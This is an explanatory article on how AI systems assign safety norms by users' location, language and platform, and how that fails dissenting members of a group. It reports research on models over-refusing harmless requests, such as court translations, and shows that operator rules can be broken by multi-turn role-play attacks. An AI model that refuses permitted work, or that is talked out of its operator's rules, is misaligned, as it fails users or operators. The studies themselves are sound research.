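# Individuals who dissent from the safety norms of their assigned group

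## What it means to dissent from an assigned group's safety norms

Some AI systems answer the same question differently for people in different communities. A chatbot may discuss a subject freely with a user in one country but refuse, shorten its answer or add a warning for a user in another. A safety norm is a rule or expectation about what an AI system should refuse, restrict, warn about or freely discuss. Group-level routing means choosing the safety norms for a conversation by the user's assigned group, which is the community the system places the user in, whether or not the user would agree. This works tolerably for people who share their assigned group's norms but badly for people who don't, and surveys find such dissenters nearly everywhere.

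In a hypothetical case, an adult lives in a country whose law restricts talk of homosexuality. She asks a chatbot how people come to know that they are gay, and where someone who thinks she might be can find support. The chatbot looks up her location, applies the local norm and replies that it cannot discuss the subject in her country. She does not hold that norm and did not ask the chatbot to apply it. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request breaks the law there.

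The system goes from her question to its reply in four steps. It picks up a signal, here the country her internet address points to, though it could also be the language she writes in, the platform she uses or a service's estimate of her age. From the signal it infers an assigned group, "people in this country". It then attaches a group profile, the set of safety norms it attributes to the group's members. Finally, it changes its answer based on that profile. Each step can introduce a mistake. She may be using a VPN, which can make her traffic appear to come from another country. The profile may misstate what people in the country think, or state it correctly and still not describe her. And the model may apply a norm about public campaigning to a private question.

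A group profile can affect a model's answers even if nobody has written it down. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 open-ended requests with no geographic content, once for each of 193 countries, and counted the answers that named the country. Without location data, the models named it at most 0.04% of the time. When a short profile block gave the user's country, the rate was 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.3% for Llama 3.1-8B. One model, asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, wrote about the tide in Kiribati. The count covers only explicit place names, so it isn't evidence about refusals, but it does show that location data can affect answers to which it isn't relevant. Col and Chan warn that people in different regions may come to receive different cultural framings without knowing it,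 unlike the woman in the case, who received a notice.

### Why developers adapt answers at all

The obvious alternative is one standard for everybody, but that standard has to come from somewhere. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in which 5% of adults in Sweden and Germany called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 39% in the United States, 80% in Kenya and Turkey, and 96% in Nigeria. Pew asked about conduct, not chatbots, and a person who disapproves of homosexuality may still want a direct answer about it. Even so, any single rule on how to discuss the subject will seem foreign to many people.

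The foreign rule is currently usually American. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, cite evidence that the perspectives of many language models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual target of training as a "Silicon Valley default". According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), few countries can develop frontier models themselves, and governments consistently ask for systems adapted to their own context. For OpenAI, this adaptation includes respecting local laws and reflecting "cultural norms and values".

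A more principled reason appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. If OpenAI trained models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company objects to this because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Those values support deferring to the person who is asking, but they do not obviously support deferring to her neighbours. If a developer hands the decision to a national majority, it avoids making its own moral judgment, but the woman in the case is still subject to someone else's judgment instead of her own.

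Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for building models that can represent diverse human values and perspectives, rather than fitting them to an average as ordinary training does. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of it.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. For a question $x$, let $W(x)$ be the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole set, so that its output $M(x) = W(x)$. Steerable pluralism adds an attribute $a$, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and requires that the answer $M(x, a)$ faithfully reflect it. Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies.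 *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

which means that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ about as often as the people in reference group $g$ do.

Suppose the woman asks each kind of model whether there is anything wrong with being gay. An Overton-pluralistic model presents both the accepting and the disapproving views. A distributionally pluralistic model calibrated to Turkish adults would express disapproval roughly four times in five, and she would get her own view only by chance. A steerable model set to her country gives the view typical of that country.

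Group-level routing is closest to the steerable form, with the important difference that the system supplies the attribute. Sorensen and colleagues mainly had customization in mind, in which users choose the perspective. They also warned that attributes as broad as a population risk stereotyping people or "flattening" them, and that members of the population may disagree among themselves, in which case an Overton-style answer may suit the question better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* cautions that a model whose answers change when someone names a group does not necessarily represent that group faithfully. For the woman, though, even an accurate account of what most people in her country think would misrepresent her own view.

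The Overton form doesn't automatically protect her either, because somebody has to decide which views fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling a population and setting a minimum threshold of support, and they allow further top-down restrictions, such as for safety. If the pollster asked only Nigerians, the 96% who disapprove would leave at most 4% for every other response, including "not a moral issue" and no reply. A modest threshold would then exclude her view.

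### Four users whom a system can confuse

A user who protests that a norm does not fit may be in any of four positions, and the repair differs for each.

The simplest case is a user whom the system has assigned to the wrong group. A Swede at home in Stockholm gets the same refusals as the woman because his employer sends all its internet traffic through an office in her country. This problem goes away once the system has his correct location.

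The woman is a dissenting member because she belongs to the assigned group but rejects some of its safety norms. Better location data would not help her and would only make the refusal more reliable. How much there is for her to dissent from also depends on how firm the norm is. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a method for fitting model answers to different groups, treats a norm as a pattern in members' preferences and scores its stability by the variance of their ratings. The lower the variance, the more the norm has "crystallized". In Evans and colleagues' figures, 49% of South Africans call homosexuality morally unacceptable, so by *SPICA*'s measure a restrictive profile for South Africa would hardly record a norm at all.

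Other people belong to several groups whose norms conflict. In the United States, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics say that homosexuality is wrong, as do 40% of men and 20% of women in Greece. Abortion is disapproved of by 93% of Muslims in Indonesia but only a third of Muslims in Israel, so neither religion nor country alone predicts a person's view well. A user may fully agree with the norms of one of her groups and disagree with those of another, in which case the answer she gets depends on which group the system happens to pick. Chen and colleagues address this by recording individuals' preferences first and then forming groups from them, so each person can belong to more than one.

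A profile can also be right when the system forms it and become outdated when the user's views change. For example, a user may have asked last year for answers that respect his church's teaching and since left the church. Whole populations' views change too. In 2013, 62% of South Africans called homosexuality wrong, 13 points above the latest figure, according to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*. Over the same period, disapproval of divorce fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya and rose from 53% to 65% in India. These surveys did not follow the same individuals, so part of the change may come from younger adults replacing older ones, but a profile built on the 2013 answers would be out of date either way.

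Some dissenters want stricter norms than their group's. In Sweden, one of the most permissive countries Pew surveyed, 36% of adults call viewing pornography morally unacceptable and 32% say the same of gambling. A Swede who wants a chatbot to keep betting tips away from him is dissenting as much as the woman is. His request is easier to grant because it restricts only his own access, while she wants the system to lift a restriction that others want in place. There is no strong reason to make both changes equally easy, and some reason not to. But a system that treats every dissenter as someone trying to get round the rules would be wrong about him, because he wants stricter ones.

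### Norms from law, from operators and from opinion

The notice in the case cites the law, but the norm behind a refusal can also come from the operator (the company that offers the chatbot) or from what most members of the group think.

ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, counts 65 UN member states that criminalise consensual same-sex acts, and at least 63 countries limit LGBTQ+ people's freedom of expression, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*. GCN's *Kazakhstan's ban on LGBTQ+ 'propaganda' signed into law* reported that Kazakhstan's president signed the ban on 30 December 2025, with a fine for a first offence and ten days in detention for a repeat offence. Stewart (2026), in *Like Russia, Kazakhstan now blocks access to LGBTQ news*, found that the ban took effect in March and that the country was blocking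 LGBTQ news by June.

It is far from clear whether such a law covers the woman's question. The Kazakh ban applies to online platforms and especially targets content open to minors, but it leaves "propaganda" undefined, as Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung's *Kasachstan verabschiedet Gesetzespaket zur Einschränkung von Informationen über LGBT-Themen* pointed out. CentrAsia's *Брюссельский надзор* (2026) reprints a report by the Russian agency TASS that Kazakhstan's deputy justice minister told the Senate the ban would affect only public propaganda. An adult's private exchange with a chatbot does not seem to fit that description. A cautious company might still refuse her, and the norm she ran into would then be the company's reading of the law, which is stricter than the minister's.

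OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates law from the other sources. It allows localization in OpenAI's own consumer products to override principles above the "guideline" level only for legal compliance. OpenAI also promises that localization may alter language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and that each response will state what kind of information was removed to comply with the law and why. If OpenAI follows these rules, only a legal requirement would justify the refusal in the case, not local disapproval alone, and she would be told so.

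Her dissent raises different questions depending on the source of the norm. If the norm is a law, the questions are whether the company has to enforce it in a private conversation, how broadly the company should read a vague text, and what risk an answer would bring her. If it is an operator's rule, she can reasonably ask for disclosure and for another service to turn to. If it is only opinion, the more basic question is why what her neighbours think should limit what she may read. These sources can overlap. Kazakhstan's law, for example, began as a citizens' petition in 2024.

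### Facebook's proposal of 2017

The idea of a regional default that individuals can change is older than chatbots. In his February 2017 open letter "Building Global Community" (reprinted in Ingram, 2017, *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto*), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people "sitting here in California" were badly placed to identify cultural norms around the world, and that a single set of standards had become less feasible with almost two billion users. He also noted that people within one culture disagree about what is objectionable.

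His scheme took account of both. Users would set their own limits on nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity, and Facebook would ask them again from time to time. Anyone who made no choice would get whatever the majority in their region had selected, "like a referendum", and could change it at any time. Facebook would remove a post only if it was more objectionable than the most permissive setting allowed. It would hide other posts from users whose settings ruled them out, or show those users a warning first. In the running case, the region is the signal and the majority's choice is the group profile. The settings are an override, which lets a user replace the assigned norms with others. A dissenting member could have chosen settings stricter or more permissive than the default. The scheme would have helped the woman little against a legal ban, however, since Facebook would still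 have blocked content under local law. He also did not specify in the letter how large a region was, or what would happen where no option won a majority.

Facebook seems never to have built the regional default. In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a longer plan, "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement", a copy of which is in documents released by the Dutch health ministry (VWS). Its section on user control contains no regional vote. The first control would be a safer setting, on by default for everyone, that showed less content close to the limits of the rules and that users could switch off. More flexible standards for categories such as nudity might follow "over time", once AI could reliably hide such content from people who did not want it. *A Democracy called Facebook?* recounts that the company had earlier let users vote on changes to its privacy policy, between 2009 and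 2012, generally after a proposal had drawn 7,000 comments. When the company, by then called Meta, overhauled its content rules in January 2025, Zuckerberg announced the changes himself, in remarks transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg announces major changes to Meta's content moderation policies and operations*.

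## How location, language and platform assign a user to a group

A user's location, language and platform can place her in a group from her first message, before a service has estimated her age or a model has guessed her traits from stereotyped cues. Developers choose to supply a location and operators write rules for their platforms, but differences in how a model responds across languages appear to be by-products of training.

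### Location

A language model service's software looks up the country for a user's internet address and writes it into the text the model receives. The country often goes in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation and that users don't normally see. The model doesn't receive the address itself. It produces its answer from the whole text, including the country, even if the country is irrelevant to the question.

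Col and Chan counted how often models name a user's country unprompted and compared three ways of supplying the country. One put a short profile block before the user's request. Another put the country in the system prompt, which described the model as a helpful assistant for a user there and told it to "avoid being generic". The third did both. The table shows the share of answers that named the country, with models ordered by their rate under the third method.

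| Model | Both | Profile block | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7% | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 9.3% | 12.2% |

Llama's 31.7% is about 793 times its baseline rate without a location. Some cells need care because GPT-5-nano's figure for both methods rests on 5,363 answers, and Col and Chan list 1,714 hits for Llama's profile block, which would be 8.9% of 19,300 answers, not 22.3%. The system prompt's instruction to avoid being generic may also have raised the rates by encouraging local detail.

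Even so, the effect is large and depends heavily on formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the country about four times as often when the location was in a profile block as when it was in the system prompt. Where an engineer puts the location can therefore affect how strongly a model treats someone as "a user in Fiji". All five models named the country most often for users in Oceania, and least or second least often for users in Asia.

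Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Models then wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown", and Llama's rate rose to between 0.48% and 2.86%, or 12 to 72 times its baseline. They express the leakage rate with a location, $\lambda_c$, as a product:

$$\lambda_c = \lambda_0 \cdot \alpha_{\text{struct}} \cdot \alpha_{\text{sem}}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the baseline, $\alpha_{\text{struct}}$ is the effect of having a location field at all, and $\alpha_{\text{sem}}$ is the further effect of putting a real country in it. For Llama with both methods, the product is roughly 0.04% × 72 × 11, or 31.7%. The factor of 72 is less reliable than it looks, because a hit in the "Unknown" condition is any answer containing that word, which can appear for ordinary reasons, while a hit in the baseline is the name of a country. The odd phrases do show that an empty field isn't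 the same as no field, so a user who declines to share her location may get different answers than she would from a system with no location field.

Col and Chan also tried to train the habit away by fine-tuning two of the models on examples that paired every country with the same neutral answer, but neither model's rate changed significantly. Llama's went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%. They point out that a service may put location in a prompt for different purposes, such as logging or regional safety routing. If a developer supplies a country so that the model can apply a legal restriction, it may therefore also affect a poem the model writes.

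The experiment's place-name results don't measure safety behaviour, and its only evidence on refusals is incidental. Safety filters blocked some story prompts, mostly in GPT-5-nano, and Col and Chan report no geographic pattern in the blocked prompts. Those prompts involved superpowers and conflict, subjects on which national norms differ little. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that each model refused at similar rates across countries, but it varied the content's country, not the user's. It is still unknown whether a location line alone makes a model refuse more.

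Some localization is deliberate. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The company also promises to identify any information that localization adds to answers in its consumer products. A metaphor about the tide in Kiribati would go unidentified despite this promise, because nobody decided to add it.

Location is a roughly accurate guide to which law applies, since laws mostly bind people where they are, but a poor guide to what someone believes or which community they belong to. If the woman who asked about being gay spends a week in Stockholm, the lookup places her among Swedes and she gets her answer, but she is refused again when she flies home. A migrant has the same problem for years. Someone on a VPN may get the norms of a country she has never visited, and then even the inference about which law applies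 is wrong.

### Language

When a question depends on local rules and the user names no country, a model often assumes one based on the language of the question. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", in English and in Mandarin. An annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed. With no system prompt, the four American models assumed Chinese rules in 0.4% of answers to the English prompts and 42.9% of answers to the Chinese ones. For the three Chinese models, the figures were 7.8% and 61.7%. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of all answers in English assumed American rules, and 53.3% of those in Chinese assumed Chinese rules.

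Chinese prompts led to a third country at most 1.1% of the time for either set of models. A Mandarin speaker in Singapore who asks what she may legally say in public is likely to get general principles, a comparison of several countries, or the law of China. Wang and Suresh list immigrants, international students, diaspora communities and heritage speakers among the people this misplaces, and recommend that a system ask for the user's location when it matters. Their prompts were bare noun phrases, but real users often give more context. Providers may also add hidden instructions, so the audit describes how the deployed systems behave without showing why.

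A change in moral judgment is harder to spot than an answer that cites the wrong country's tax office. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested 13 models on 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. The models had to judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese. Most models were more lenient in Chinese overall.

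Switching a conversation to Chinese changes two things at once: the language the model reads and the language in which it writes out its reasoning. Li and colleagues separated them by instructing models to reason in one language about a story in the other, which nine of the models could do. Let $Y(s,t)$ be the share of verdicts against the narrator when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$. A model's sensitivity to reasoning language is then

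$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\left|Y(s,\text{Chinese}) - Y(s,\text{English})\right|,$$

and its sensitivity to input language is the same quantity with the two roles exchanged. On average, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas, and changing the input language moved it by 3.5. The Chinese dilemmas gave nearly the same two figures.

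The language a user types in matters more to her than an average effect half as large would suggest. Li and colleagues also counted how many verdicts flipped. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two manipulations flipped about equal numbers, and on the Chinese ones, four models were more sensitive to the language of the story. Flips caused by the input language must have gone in both directions and partly cancelled out in the average. Because a user gets a single verdict, the number of flips is a better guide to her risk than the average.

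Changing the language mostly changes how severe a model's verdicts are. Li and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each verdict from how strongly a story involves considerations such as care, equality, loyalty and authority. The coefficients show how much each consideration affects a model's verdicts, and the intercept shows how harsh the verdicts are in general. Across languages, the coefficients kept nearly the same order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order), but the intercept changed. This suggests that a user who switches to Chinese gets more lenient verdicts that reflect largely the same values.

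Conclusions about the mechanism need caution because the instruction to think as "a native Chinese speaker" may have led models to play a character, and their reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long. Some models also largely did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story.

Language has a larger effect when a model doesn't already make the same choice nearly every time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed side in a fictional strategy game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. With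 a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%, which is not significantly different from 93%. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, and four of those launched nearly every time in every language.

The Japanese result could reflect a Japanese norm about nuclear weapons. Touchent suggests something similar, pointing to Japanese vocabulary for the victims of the atomic bombs. But the results in other languages fit this explanation badly. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet went from 40% to 0% in French, while Gemini Pro 3.1 went from 53% to 100%. If using French made the models follow a French norm, both should have moved in the same direction.

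*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open models in six languages with judgments collected from people in each of those languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Few of the models' links between moral values and verdicts matched those in the human communities. A Hindi speaker who dissents from the usual views of Hindi speakers therefore can't assume that a model's Hindi answers represent those views, and the norm assigned to them may be one that nobody holds.

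Refusals and warnings also vary with language, even among people who share a country and an employer. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries of its case documents, some of which describe sexual violence in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 100 sensitive passages from the court's public rulings, in German, French, Italian and English. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French and 1.9% of requests to translate into German. Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate but attached a warning to 41.2% of its translations into English, about twice its rate for the other languages. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings in any language.

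Users who explain themselves do not necessarily get more help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small models and found that they were more likely to refuse a harmless request when it was preceded by a claim of professional authority. The increase was much larger in French than in German.

Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the differences to uneven safety training, which would explain why the language treated most strictly varies by model. Presumably no developer meant to be stricter with French speakers. A clerk who is refused in French therefore has no stated rule to dissent from, whereas the woman whose chatbot cited her country's law could dispute the law or the company's reading of it. The clerk could ask a colleague to repeat the request in German, but the result wouldn't show much about whether language caused the refusal, because about 27% of the variation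 in the models' behaviour came from chance differences between identical requests.

### Platform

On a platform, the operator chooses the norms and writes them into the system prompt, and they apply to every user. The system treats anyone who uses the platform as the kind of person the operator had in mind.

Developers intend their models to give these instructions weight. Anthropic says its Claude models must balance their helpfulness among three "principals": Anthropic itself, operators and end users. OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority, and OpenAI has built a set of 596 prompts to test how well models keep to the spec, including this clause. OpenAI ranks operators above users, so if an operator rules out a subject and a user asks about it, the operator's instruction normally takes precedence. OpenAI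 has promised never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT, and not those that other companies build on its models.

How firmly operators' norms hold depends on how the user pushes against them. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, generated 300 policies for businesses in 30 industries and placed them in the system prompts of six models. The policies mostly concern matters that ordinary safety training doesn't cover. For example, a school's assistant might have to avoid editing students' essays. When a user asked once for something the policy prohibited, the models clearly broke it less than 4% of the time. Against an automated adversary that could try five strategies of up to seven turns each, they broke from 25% (GPT-4o) to 84% (Qwen3-8B) of the rules, and role-play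 was among the most effective tactics. These models are now old, and the automated judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who wants dissent to be open, because a student who invents a story has a fair chance of getting round the essay rule, while one who says plainly that it shouldn't apply to her will almost certainly be refused.

Operators who try to make a platform safer may also get something other than what they wanted. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing requests that might enable harm. They borrowed a method from psychology, signal detection theory, to separate better judgment from greater reluctance. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests a model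 refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

A model with a higher $d'$ is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and a model with a lower $c$ refuses more of both. $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and every model shifted in that direction. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. With $d'$ fixed at 2.4, a typical value in the study, lowering $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. The evidence for the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, is limited because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on samples of only 28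 to 30 requests.

An operator who writes a cautious prompt with its most fragile users in mind thus makes the model more cautious with everybody, and people with harmless questions get less help. Those who chose the platform for its strictness may find this reasonable, but many people use a platform because they have no other. Suppose an adult at evening classes has only the chatbot her college pays for, and the operator wrote its rules for thirteen-year-olds. She is a misassigned user, and her presence on the platform is very weak evidence of what she would accept. A thirteen-year-old who objects to the same rules is a dissenting member, but he too may have had no other chatbot to use.

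The three signals can also conflict. A nurse in Stockholm might write in Chinese to her hospital's chatbot, which operates under the hospital's instructions. OpenAI's ordering puts those instructions above hers, but it doesn't determine whether Swedish or Chinese norms should shape the rest of the answer, because location and language aren't instructions.

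## Where a group's norms come from and how many members disagree with them

After a system assigns a user to a group, it needs a profile of that group's norms. Researchers have drawn these norms from regulators' documents, local experts and ratings by the group's own members. The choice of source determines whose views represent the group, and most of these methods lose information about dissent within it.

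### Regulators and experts

A regulator's text is the easiest source of a group's norms to find. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a safety test for 13 language settings from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI. GPT-5 listed what each document prohibits, article by article. A second pass merged the rules for each language and sorted them into risk categories. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the extraction five times for five languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. Legal professionals found the rules close to the sources.

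The rules are therefore probably faithful to the documents, but the documents are a poor guide to what speakers of each language want. All the Arabic rules come from two Saudi documents, so an Egyptian or Lebanese user would get norms from a foreign government. The Spanish rules come from the EU AI Act, although most Spanish speakers live in the Americas. The English rules draw partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Many of the rules also concern companies more than conversations. The German rules cover conformity marking, and five of the Japanese rules concern a duty to cooperate with government policy.

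The test also leaves out disputable cases. Five models judged whether each example broke a rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept the example only if at least four agreed. Human annotators then agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. This agreement rate doesn't measure how many annotators would want a chatbot to follow the rule. Zhao and colleagues claim only to test consistency with the documents.

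In *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote the norms, working from questions by local experts. The experts were 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and human rights advocates, who had written the questions for a Google-led project. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. GPT-5 received each question with its country and topic and wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave. The rules for Nigeria are therefore a model's guess about what suits the country.

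Abdullahi and colleagues then used Google Translate to translate the rules and some sample dialogues into African languages. Four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, checked 20 items apiece for meaning and cultural fit, and the researchers used their judgments to set an automatic quality threshold for every language. Only 98 of 388 Igbo test items passed. Nobody asked Igbo speakers at large whether they accepted the rules. Models that check conversations against such rules also did worse in the African languages. DeepSeek-3.1's F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, fell from 98.4 in English to 80.6.

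Experts also disagree with each other. A religious leader and a human rights advocate would probably give very different advice on how a chatbot should answer the woman who asked about being gay, and a single set of rules per question can't record that disagreement. Experts also don't reliably predict what other people will find harmful. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images by specialists in safety policy and by 630 people of varied backgrounds. The two groups differed most over bias, where the wider pool often saw harm in images that the specialists considered safe. Local experts might do better, because these specialists had expertise in policies rather than in a particular community.

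### Members' own ratings

Asking members directly comes closest to having a group state its own norms. Chen and colleagues do this in SPICA, which starts with a "scenario bank." Each scenario has a prompt and five kinds of response: a refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, several perspectives, or the model's own opinion. People from each group rate how appropriate each response is, from 1 to 5, and the bank keeps every individual's ratings.

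SPICA then scores each scenario's stability, or how far members' ratings agree, and its contrast, or how much individuals care which response the model gives. If $r_p(x,y)$ is person $p$'s rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the two scores are

$$\text{stability}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_p r_p(x,y)\right], \qquad \text{contrast}(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_y r_p(x,y)\right].$$

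A group split between people who want a refusal and people who want an opinion has high contrast and low stability.

When a user asks something new, SPICA ranks the stored scenarios by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question, their stability and their contrast, with weights set by a regression. The top scenarios go into the model's prompt as examples to imitate. In the version that worked best, each example includes the response the group liked most and the one it liked least. Dissent therefore affects which examples SPICA selects, but the examples show only the group's overall preference.

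Chen and colleagues tested this on four groups of Americans, divided by party and by whether they took part in religious activities. They recruited 544 people to rate the scenarios but guaranteed only two ratings of each scenario from each group, which is very few for detecting dissent. If 30% of a group reject a response that the other 70% accept, two members picked at random will agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The variance of their ratings will then be zero, as if nobody dissented.

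Another 120 people rated the final answers. With GPT-4o, SPICA's answers scored 0.072 points higher than the model's ordinary answers on a five-point scale, but across all groups SPICA had no significant advantage over choosing examples by similarity alone. Its benefits were more even across groups, however. When Chen and colleagues used similarity alone, both Republican groups preferred the ordinary answers, whereas with SPICA all four groups slightly preferred the adapted ones. Because these gains are group averages of only 0.05 to 0.10 points, many members could still have liked the adapted answers less.

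A developer can also train a model on a group's ratings instead of examples. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. They fine-tuned seven models on one group's ratings at a time, and GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

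Members of the same group often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. How Ali and colleagues handled this disagreement affected toxicity more than whether they used men's or women's ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority's rating and 0.039 for only the items on which all raters agreed. The last reduction was probably small because raters disagreed on about 85% of items, which left little training data. Averaging the ratings leaves one value per item, as a majority vote does, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating, so a majority vote seems to discard useful information from the minority.

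However, lower toxicity doesn't mean that the minority got the answers it wanted. Like the court clerk who is refused in French, a dissenting member has no written rule to object to.

### How many people a profile gets wrong

To find out how many members a profile misrepresents, researchers need many ratings of the same item from people whose groups they know. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides such ratings from 104 Americans, after excluding 19 others for poor work. Each rater judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

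*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) discusses one of these conversations, in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%).

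Suppose a system must either show or block a reply. A person is mismatched if the system shows a reply she called unsafe or blocks one she didn't.

| Rule | White raters mismatched (of 25) | Black raters mismatched (of 23) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it to everyone | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Block it for everyone | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Follow each group's majority | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Routing by race does better than either single rule here, but it still goes against the judgment of a third of these people.

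The table counts "unsure" ratings as "safe", and up to eight of the 48 people may have been unsure. Routing mismatches seven fewer people than blocking, but leaving out the unsure raters would shrink that advantage by one person for each White rater removed, and it would disappear if at least seven were White. If the unsure ratings were spread evenly across the raters, about two White and two Black raters would drop out, and routing would mismatch 14 of the remaining 44 people, compared with 19 for blocking.

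These samples are small, so even if the raters were random samples of their groups, the 95% intervals would run from about 20% to 56% for White Americans and from 49% to 84% for Black Americans. Homan and colleagues also chose the conversation to illustrate disagreement, so other conversations may divide people less. A single "yes" to any safety question made a conversation "unsafe", even if the rater did not want it blocked. Some dissenters may also have been removed before the count, because an unusually high rate of disagreement with the other raters was one reason to suspect poor work. Homan and colleagues did inspect suspected raters by hand before removing them.

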